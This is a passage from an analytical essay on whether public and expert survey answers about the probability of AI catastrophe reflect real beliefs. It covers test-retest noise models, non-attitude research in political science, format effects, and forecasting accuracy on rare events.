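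Some formats measure forecasting skill more reliably than others. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in two surveys was 0.26 for the first format and 0.58 for the second. These correlations don't measure how closely people repeat their own numbers, though. The second format would also need changing for AI extinction. Asked how many people AI will kill by 2100, someone with a 2% credence in extinction would name a figure short of extinction even at the 95% level.

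### Noise among the highest answers

Even when people do have credences, random error can distort survey results. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that this error alone can make the same people look both too sure and not sure enough.

Suppose a weather forecaster has exactly the right credence in rain every day, and it is 50%, 70% and 90% on 100 days each. The forecaster states the right figure half the time and is otherwise equally likely to go 20 points too high or too low, but says "90%" whenever the answer would be higher than that. They will then say "90%" on 75 of the days when the chance is 90% and on 25 of the days when it is 70%. It rains on 85% of those days, so the forecaster looks overconfident. But on the days when the chance is 90%, their average answer is 85%, which looks underconfident. Harvey (1997) objects that people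 who explain overconfidence this way seem to mean something different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain.

Noise could also affect figures such as the 38% of AI researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Suppose every researcher had a steady credence of 5%, but on any given day a random quarter of them typed 10% or more. Journalists would report that a quarter of researchers see a risk of at least 10%. A second survey would find the same share and seem to confirm it, although three quarters of the people in that group would have given a lower number the first time. Only a survey that asked the same people again could reveal this.

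### Misread memories and imagined futures

Noise may also push small probabilities upwards. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting how many include the event. Each time, there is a small chance d that they misread a case, counting the event as present when it was absent or the other way round. If the event is really present in a share p of the cases, they correctly count p(1 − d) and wrongly add (1 − p)d, so the average estimate is

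p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The mistakes raise the average estimate for a rare event, because the event is absent from nearly all the cases and so nearly every mistake counts it as present. If d, the chance of miscounting a case, is 0.05, a person whose underlying credence is 1 in 30 million will give an average answer of 5.000003%.

Nobody can recall a past extinction, so this account fits AI catastrophe awkwardly. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people can also imagine cases, and that they don't take the resulting count at face value. Someone who has lost the lottery every week doesn't conclude that winning is impossible. On this model, a person who imagines N cases and finds the event in S of them answers

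(S + b) / (N + 2b)

The number b represents a general expectation about probabilities, which the person applies to every question. They answer as if they had seen b extra cases with the event and b without it. Someone who imagines ten futures, none with a catastrophe, and whose b is 0.5, will answer 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%.

| Underlying credence | Average answer with misreading (d = 0.05) | Average answer with imagined futures (N = 10, b = 0.5) |
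|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models compress the bottom of the scale so much that very different credences produce nearly the same answer. In the second model, if a person with a credence of 2% imagines ten futures, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a catastrophe. They would then give the same 4.5% as someone whose credence is 1 in 30 million.

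If d equals b / (N + 2b), the two models predict the same average answers but different patterns when the same person answers repeatedly. Suppose a person with a credence close to zero considers ten cases each time. Under the misreading model, they will answer 0% about 60% of the time, 10% about 32% of the time, and something higher otherwise. If they are instead adjusting for a small sample, they will answer 4.5% every time.

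In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues used this difference to compare the models. In four experiments, people answered each question three times, and the researchers compared the average of the three answers with their scatter. The results supported the adjustment in all four, although they don't rule out some misreading. One experiment asked about one-off future events, such as an early general election in the UK. The best-fitting values were 6.43 imagined cases and a b of 0.29, so people who never imagined an event happening would give it a probability of 0.29 / (6.43 + 0.58), or about 4%.

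This makes a steady answer weaker evidence of a credence about AI. A person who has never considered extinction from AI might imagine half a dozen futures, find no catastrophe in any of them and answer 4%. Next month they could do the same and answer 4% again. The number would come from b, which has nothing to do with AI. The teacher's answers near 5% could come from b too, and one way to check would be to ask whether the teacher also gives about 5% for asteroids.

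### Sums in which the noise cancels

Costello and Watts found a way to look past the noise by combining several answers from the same person. For any two events A and B, the laws of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In their model, the average estimate of a probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. The formula adds two of the four estimates and subtracts the other two, so the d's cancel. Suppose the chance of cold weather is 50%, of rain 40%, of both 30% and of at least one 60%. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 50%, 42%, 34% and 58%. The last three are wrong, but 50 + 42 − 34 − 58 is still 0.

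In the first experiment, 83 people judged twelve pairs of weather events in Ireland. In 49% of cases, they contradicted themselves by rating a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts. Yet the sum, which should be zero, averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The cancellation was less exact in a second experiment with 66 people, where the same sum averaged −3.9 and another that should also be zero averaged 3.8.

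The model predicts that other sums, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), will average d, and that some will average 2d. Four sums of the first type had similar averages, and two of the second type averaged about twice as much. Costello and Watts also used these sums to estimate d for each person, and people with a higher d contradicted themselves more often.

These results suggest that people's judgments about the weather are more orderly than their individual answers. They don't show that misreading causes the errors, because the Bayesian sampler predicts the same average sums. They also don't show that people had the probabilities in mind beforehand, because in both models people do the counting when asked.

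The method could in principle correct an estimate of AI risk. Suppose someone puts extinction by 2100 at 6% from AI, 7% from other causes and 8% from any cause. The first two should add up to the third, so the leftover is 6 + 7 − 8 = 5 points. Taking d to be 0.05 gives an underlying credence in extinction from AI of (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 1.1%. But rounding can change the result. If the person had rounded the third answer down from 8.5%, the corrected figure would be about 1.6%, though it would stay at about 1.1% if they had instead rounded the first answer up from 5.5%. About 55% of the answers in the weather experiments were multiples of 5, and no correction based on such coarse answers could recover a credence of 1 in 30 million.

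### Answers below the floor

Both models can explain why members of the public who think extinction from AI is extremely unlikely might still put it at several per cent, but not why the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave a median of 1 in 30 million when asked for an answer as "1 in X". A person who reached 4.5% by imagining ten futures should write "1 in 22" in that format. To reach 1 in 30 million with b at 0.5, they would have to imagine about 15 million futures without a single catastrophe, which would take nearly six months at one per second.

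More random error wouldn't explain the steep fall in the median, because it would push some answers up and others down. The respondents who gave the tiny numbers may have compared AI catastrophe with the other events on the list and judged it less likely than a newborn becoming president. They probably didn't count imagined futures.

The models also don't account well for answers in percentages. The Institute's respondents gave a median of 0.001% for extinction from AI by 2030, far below any floor of 4% or 5%. They must have reached so low a figure through a step that neither model includes, perhaps by ruling out a catastrophe so soon and then choosing a number that looked close enough to zero.

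### The study nobody seems to have done

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which the same people answered the same question about AI catastrophe twice without getting new information in between. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience before and after a talk about the danger. The XPT's forecasters gave estimates before and after months of discussion. The Institute's follow-up with the public used a different response format and added reference risks. Carlsmith's remark that his estimate moves with his mood is closer to such a test, but it is only one person's self-report.

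A suitable study would not be difficult to run. In *A new scale for assessing perceptions of chance* (2000), Woloshin and colleagues tested ways of asking about health risks, including chances below 1%, and surveyed people again after about two weeks. Researchers could ask several hundred members of the public and several hundred AI researchers for the chance of an AI catastrophe three times, two weeks apart. Half would answer in percentages and half as "1 in X", and neither group would be given reference risks. The third time, some people in each group would switch formats.

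The survey should include the same question about asteroids and supervolcanoes, to identify people who give one small number for everything. It should also ask whether respondents have read or talked about AI since the last round, and whether they remember their previous answer. A gap of two weeks is long enough for many people to forget their number, but short enough to limit how much they learn from the news.

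If people gave similar answers every time, whichever format was used, they would have a fairly definite degree of belief. If their answers were steady within each format but thousands of times lower as "1 in X", they would have a consistent habit of answering in each format, but probably no belief more precise than "very unlikely". If a person's answers were no closer to each other than to a stranger's, we could learn almost nothing from a single answer about what that person believes.

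The first survey might create a credence, as it could for the bus driver. If so, people's answers should change more between the first and second rounds than between the second and third. The researchers could also look separately at people who had forgotten their first answer. If those people still gave nearly the same number for AI, and a different one for asteroids, memory of the survey would be a poor explanation for the consistency.

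## Check whether there was an opinion to report

When someone's answer changes from one survey to the next, they may never have had an opinion, or they may have one that fits the question badly. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s, using surveys that asked the same people the same questions years apart. They call an answer a *non-attitude* if the person had no opinion before being asked.

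### Fixed opinions and coin flips

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 paper by the political scientist Philip Converse, describes a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been more accurate predictors. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest were answering at random.

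Converse tested this with a question about whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business. On this theory, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. The people who hadn't switched would include some with fixed opinions and some who had picked the same side twice by chance. The theory predicted a correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for everyone else. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

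By Converse's estimate, fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on this question. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 have one and the other 80 flip coins. After two interviews, 60 people have given the same answer twice, 40 of them by chance. After three interviews, 40 people have given the same answer every time, and half of them are still guessing. So someone who says in three polls in a row that AI threatens human survival may still have no opinion about it.

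The match is impressive, but Converse had picked the question that seemed most likely to fit the theory, and the other questions fitted less well. He chose it partly because little had happened in those years to change a real opinion about power and housing. The same test would be harder to interpret for AI, because people who switched sides might have been reacting to the news.

### Blaming the question

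Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that vague questions caused nearly all of this inconsistency. In his account, each answer combines a steady opinion with an error made in fitting that opinion to the question. If the errors are unrelated to each other, the 1956 and 1958 answers should predict the 1960 answer equally well. Converse found that they did, so this pattern alone can't settle the dispute.

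Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the set questions about it, so the questions apparently worked well enough for people who already cared. Achen's analysis, however, suggested that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions. Achen also pointed out that Converse had to revise the questions before putting them to politicians, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

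Later evidence partly favours Converse. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman report in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that when researchers measured political knowledge with tests, chance affected well-informed people's answers less. But well-informed people may also be better at making sense of a vague question.

The AI researchers' survey question about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague in the way Achen had in mind. A researcher might think there is a 15% chance that AI will end up running the economy while people live comfortably, and a 5% chance of anything worse. If the researcher counts the comfortable future as disempowerment one day but not the next, they will answer 20% and then 5% without changing their opinion. A sharper definition, such as the XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors, should make this person's answers steadier,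 but it would help much less with someone who had no opinion.

### Opinions about a law that didn't exist

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first offered people the chance to say they had no opinion. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran further experiments with invented issues and concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that such answers come largely from the pressure to answer, which depends on how interviewers ask the question and respond to "don't know".

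A similar difference appeared on real issues in a 1987 American survey that Zaller and Feldman analysed. Among the people who knew least about politics, 38% gave no opinion when the question offered that option, compared with 4% when it didn't. Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey had no "don't know" box, so anyone without an opinion had to pick a range or skip the question.

People who give opinions on an invented law may be guessing what it is and applying an attitude they already have, rather than answering at random. In 2006 the polling company Ipsos MORI asked people in Britain about a fictitious "Agricultural Trade Bill", and 11% supported or opposed it. Labour voters were more likely to support it, perhaps because they thought it was about helping poor countries. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, but those who knew more about politics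 were less likely to.

An answer about extinction from AI could likewise come from a real attitude to something else, such as distrust of technology companies. Such an answer would be fairly steady and fit with the person's other views, even if they had never considered whether AI could kill everyone. Pollsters could check for this by including an invented danger with a technical-sounding name and telling respondents afterwards that it wasn't real. If a quarter of them gave a probability for the invented danger, we should expect that many of the answers about AI were also formed only when the question was asked.

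### When 50% means "no idea"

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that people who answer "50%" often mean that they have no idea. Such answers can distort the mean. If 90 people put extinction from AI at 2% and ten people with no idea answer 50%, the mean is 6.8%, more than three times what anybody with an opinion believes, while the median is still 2%.

In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the share of respondents who put human extinction at 50% or more rose from 6% for the next 50 years to 30% for the next 500. Extinction is bound to be more likely over a longer period, but respondents also became less sure of their answers, with median confidence falling from 80 to 57 out of 100. Some of those who gave high answers for 500 years may therefore have meant that they didn't know.

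The middle box at the Harvard event was labeled "roughly a coin flip", so both a person who thought the chances were even and a person with no idea could choose it. Asking everyone who chose it which they meant could separate the two groups.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman reject both Converse's and Achen's explanations. In their view, few people have a fixed opinion on most political issues, but few have nothing to go on either. Most carry around a mixture of *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side or the other, and they build an answer from these in three steps:

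1. The question brings some of their considerations to mind. Which ones come up is partly chance, but those they have thought about recently are more likely to.
2. They average the considerations that have come to mind. If there is only one, it decides the answer.
3. They choose the option that fits best.

In the 1987 survey, a teacher told interviewers in May that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cuts because the government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may have held both views all along.

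Suppose that 30% of someone's considerations about AI catastrophe are alarming, such as a warning from Hinton, and 70% are reassuring, such as the silly mistakes that a chatbot made last week. A pollster asks whether AI is a serious threat to human survival. Three considerations come to mind, and the person says yes if at least two are alarming. The chance of this is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

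So the person says yes 21.6% of the time. The chance that they give different answers in two interviews is

2 × 0.216 × 0.784 ≈ 0.34

People who have thought more about a subject should have more considerations to draw on, which makes their answers steadier even if the mixture is the same:

| Considerations that come to mind | Chance of saying yes | Chance that two interviews disagree |
|---|---|---|
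| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 34% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 18% |
| 15 | 5% | 9.5% |

An earlier question can also change which considerations come to mind. If the pollster has just asked about military drones, perhaps half of the person's considerations will be alarming, and the chance of a yes rises from 21.6% to 50%. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War poll in which only 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when they had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

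We can extend the model to probabilities. Suppose a reassuring consideration alone would lead this person to answer 0.1%, an alarming one would lead them to answer 10%, and they average the considerations they remember on a logarithmic scale. With three considerations in mind, they will answer 0.1% about 34% of the time, roughly 0.5% about 44% of the time, roughly 2% about 19% of the time, and 10% about 3% of the time. Their answers can differ by a factor of 100 even though they haven't changed their mind. The answers vary because the person remembers different reasons each time, whereas in the noise models of probability judgment they vary because people misread memories or imagine only a small number of futures.

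The 1987 survey provides some direct evidence for the model. In one version, interviewers asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered, and repeated the interview a month later. Depending on the issue, 50% to 59% of people whose remarks were evenly split between the two sides gave the same answer both times, compared with 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all pointed the same way. But conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone's answer would change. People often seem not to notice that they have mixed views, which is another reason not to treat confidence as a sign of a settled opinion.

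When interviewers had half of the sample think about a question before answering, their answers were no steadier overall, and those of less informed people were less steady. This contradicted the prediction that thinking first would bring more considerations to mind and so make answers steadier. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because only the other half could easily opt out of answering. Zaller and Feldman suggest that people who are asked to think may come up with arguments that don't represent how they feel. So telling respondents to think carefully about AI won't necessarily reveal what they believed beforehand.

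Zaller later wrote that the core of the model remained sound, but that it understated the opinions people hold and may be unable to express in a survey. A person could have been uneasy about AI for years and still given a different answer each time they were asked.

If the model is right, our imaginary respondent had a mixture of considerations before the survey, 30% of them alarming. Over many interviews, their answers would centre on about 0.4%. But they had never worked out that figure, and a single interview would probably not reveal it.

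### Naming AI without a prompt

People's unprompted answers are some guide to what was already on their minds. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked people in Britain to choose up to three causes of extinction from a list.

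| Cause of extinction | Named without a list (2024) | Chosen from a list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. That gave AI more chances to appear in the open survey, yet it came up only about half as often. (Nuclear weapons also did worse there, but many people simply wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately.)

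Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may never have thought of extinction from AI but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may have thought of it but been afraid of looking silly. An American poll that Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023 slightly supports the second. About 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, but when asked how many other people thought so, their average guess was 18%. But respondents may just have overestimated how worried others were.

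A person can also have a credence in extinction from AI but not name AI because three other dangers seem more likely, so we can't conclude that the other 91% had no credence. But if a survey asks all of them for a percentage, it will get numbers from many people who hadn't thought of AI as a leading danger a minute earlier. Naming AI doesn't reveal a person's credence either, since someone could list it third and still think extinction from AI extremely unlikely.

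Questions about concern get much higher figures. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and in a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" could mean that people think the outcome is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably be concerned about it, so we can infer little about anyone's credence even from the 73% figure.

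In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 4% chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction. About 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities was unsure whether its questions measured real attitudes, since the topic was probably new to most respondents.

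### Before and after a talk

At the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares could see how much an hour of argument changed people's answers. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by one box, to 60–80%, and the mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments:

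| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Zaller and Feldman's model would predict this. Suppose a newcomer has ten considerations, three of them alarming, and the talk adds five more alarming ones. The alarming share rises from 30% to 53%. For an expert who starts with a hundred considerations, thirty of them alarming, the same five would raise the share from 30% to only 33%, and the expert has probably heard them all before.

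Before the talk, the newcomers' estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who knew the subject well. Nobody could have told from the numbers alone whose answers were more likely to change.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so these figures don't describe the public. The results also don't show a lasting change in belief. People had just heard the arguments, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Asking the same people again three months later would show whether the newcomers kept their higher estimates or returned to their earlier ones. The experts' steady answers are only weak evidence of firm opinions, because there were ten experts and most of the boxes were 15 or 20 points wide.

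### Are attitudes becoming firmer?

More Americans seem to be worried about AI than in 2023, although YouGov and Quinnipiac asked different questions. But an attitude can become more common without becoming firmer. The 73% who said they were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll could be partly different people each day, as could the AI researchers who give a risk of at least 10%. If everyone had the same mixed feelings and a 73% chance of saying they were concerned in each interview, 39% would change their answer between two interviews.

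Growing alarm can make a person's answers less consistent. If the share of alarming considerations in our imaginary respondent's mind rose from 30% to 50%, they would say yes more than twice as often. But the chance that they would give different answers in two interviews would also rise, from 34% to 50%.

*Belief Systems Today*, a 2006 review of research that followed Converse's work, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Pollsters could check whether more people hold such attitudes about AI by looking for changes that a rise in concern alone wouldn't produce. If more people do, fewer should choose "no opinion" when a survey offers it, an earlier question about drones or medicine should affect answers less, and people interviewed twice should give more similar reasons each time.

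The easiest check would be to repeat the British open question. If 30% of people now named AI without a prompt, and about the same share picked it from a list, many more people would be thinking of the idea before a pollster raised it. We would still have to ask them more than once to find out whether they had a view about how likely an AI catastrophe was.

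## Decide how much weight a newly formed number deserves

If repeated interviews showed that a respondent had no view about AI catastrophe until a pollster asked, their answer of 2% would not be evidence of what they believed the day before. It could still be a good estimate of the risk, because people often work out correct answers to questions they have never considered.

### One gamble, two answers

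Research on gambling gives one reason to discount such numbers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people often put a higher price on a bet they had turned down, ran one of their experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a typical pair of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
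- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose each about equally often, but about 88% of the time they set a higher selling price for the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. People seem to start from the amount they could win when setting a price and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas they pay more attention to the odds when choosing between bets.

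Economists tried to eliminate this inconsistency by raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions, but mostly failed. It did disappear in experiments where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost money whenever they were inconsistent. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Surveys about AI extinction offer no feedback and no penalty for inconsistency, so respondents may likewise start from whatever numbers the format suggests.

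But AI will or won't wipe out humanity whatever anybody answers, and the evidence supports some estimates of that risk better than others. Preferences may not work this way. Slovic's article opens with a joke in which a baseball umpire says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", and the same may be true of a gambler's taste in bets.

A new number also deserves less weight because nobody has checked it against the person's other beliefs. A 2% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100, is about 1 in 3,700 each year, which is about 80 times a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning. A respondent who saw this might accept it or say 2% was far too high. Someone who has held an estimate for years has had more chances to notice such a conflict.

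### Too unreliable for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any existing estimate of this risk, including those that experts spent months on. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar events, which insurers use, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. The second is a physical model, like the one scientists use to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. There is no comparable model for AI. The third is personal judgement, which a sceptic has reason to trust only if the forecaster has done well on comparable questions.

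The XPT's results support part of this argument. After months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts still put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

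Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do with AI owes them a reason, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor one. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they want governments to choose policies that do some good whether the risk is high or negligible.

But it is hard to make policy without some view of how likely a danger is. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers make this point in *False Dichotomy Alert* against a different group of critics, who favour strong precautions against extreme risks. Anybody can invent a frightening story about a new technology, and a government that acts on only some of these stories has already judged those more likely than the others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the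 risk. One reader replied that if the risk is so uncertain, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers don't have to ask for them as probabilities, because there are other ways to handle uncertainty.

These objections apply no matter when a person formed their estimate. An expert who has put the risk at 10% since 2015 has no more of a record or model to support that number than one who settled on it this morning.

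### Seventeen times twenty-three

Most people have no belief about what 17 × 23 is. If asked, they can work out that it is 391, and that answer deserves full weight even though it is new. They can also check it by calculating (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 20² − 3² = 400 − 9 = 391. Someone who has misremembered the answer as 381 since school has a worse belief, even though it is older.

A number can therefore be reliable even if it is newly formed. We can trust 391 as the answer to 17 × 23 because multiplication gives a different answer when the facts change (17 × 24 is 408) and the same answer when only the wording changes, for example if the question is about 17 boxes of 23 eggs. An estimate of AI risk should likewise respond to evidence about AI and not to the answer format. The public's answers changed considerably with the format.

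Holding a number for years doesn't guarantee that it tracks the evidence either. Someone who heard a podcaster say 10% three years ago and has believed it ever since may never have asked where the figure came from.

Arithmetic is an easy case because everyone agrees on the method and anyone can check the result. Forecasts of world events are a closer comparison to a credence in AI catastrophe, since people weigh incomplete evidence and reasonable people disagree.

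### How much accuracy rounding costs

If a forecaster says 63%, the 3 may or may not make the forecast more accurate. One way to find out is to round many such forecasts and see whether they get worse. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, did this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Few of the forecasters can have had a credence about most of these questions before the organisers asked.

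The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale into equal categories, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the scores. With three categories, for example, anything above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much the rounding increased the error on the median question.

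| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding increased the best forecasters' errors by the largest percentage, partly because those errors were so small to begin with. For untrained people working alone, rounding to seven categories reduced accuracy too little to distinguish from chance. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped people make finer distinctions accurately. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers had adjusted for overall accuracy.

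So a number that someone forms in response to a question can be informative, even at a fairly fine level of precision. But these forecasters had time to look things up and could revise their answers, unlike someone filling in a quick survey. They were also forecasting only 76 days ahead on average.

The results are less encouraging at the bottom of the scale, where most estimates of AI extinction lie. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at the most extreme forecasts, those of at most 14% or at least 86%. For all forecasters together, rounding these to about 7% or 93% reduced the error on the median question by 0.5%, although it raised the average error by 3.4%. But it raised superforecasters' error on the median question by about 32%. On average, a superforecaster could reliably use about eleven equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide, so estimates of 2% and 0.002%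 would both fall into the lowest one.

### Forecasts about AI that came due

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the XPT had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A single miss proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 times. But the same groups were also surprised by AI results on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

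These four misses probably all happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so we shouldn't count them as four separate failures. The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

Later forecasts show much the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents,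 to one of the prize problems.

People who follow AI closely can do much better over a short period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, who forecast the year ahead. Their median prediction for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. They were also close on most other tests, but predicted only about half of what the leading AI companies earned. Three quarters of them thought advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

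In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their estimates of long-term risks. So we can't use that accuracy to decide whether the higher or lower estimates of extinction risk are more trustworthy.

### From 30% to one in a million

Most of the evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions with middling probabilities. The organisers of the tournament that produced the superforecasters deliberately chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely, because nobody can show much skill on questions whose answers are nearly certain. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and said in their reply that no one had tested how rare events must be for this to happen.

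The usual scores also barely penalize mistakes about rare events. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01 to their expected Brier score. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but adds only 0.0001. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still vastly overstate every tiny risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One of them, however, never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

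These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the effects of luck mostly cancel out, so about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If every question is also about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Overstatement of small risks can therefore be detected in principle, although Narayanan and Kapoor claim it cannot. In practice, somebody would have to collect about 1,000 such questions with known outcomes, and we would still have to assume that skill at answering them carries over to AI.

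That assumption is doubtful because the evidence is so different. A forecaster can estimate the risk of a coup from past coups. Titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's systems, and people are mostly worried about future ones.

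### Choosing a weight

Even a poor number can move a reader's opinion a little. Suppose a reader's own starting estimate of some AI catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and then a respondent says 2%. The reader can treat the 2% as the figure that a good weighing of the evidence would give, plus some error from how the respondent reached and expressed it. Measured in log odds, the stated number should get this weight:

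weight = signal variance / (signal variance + elicitation variance)

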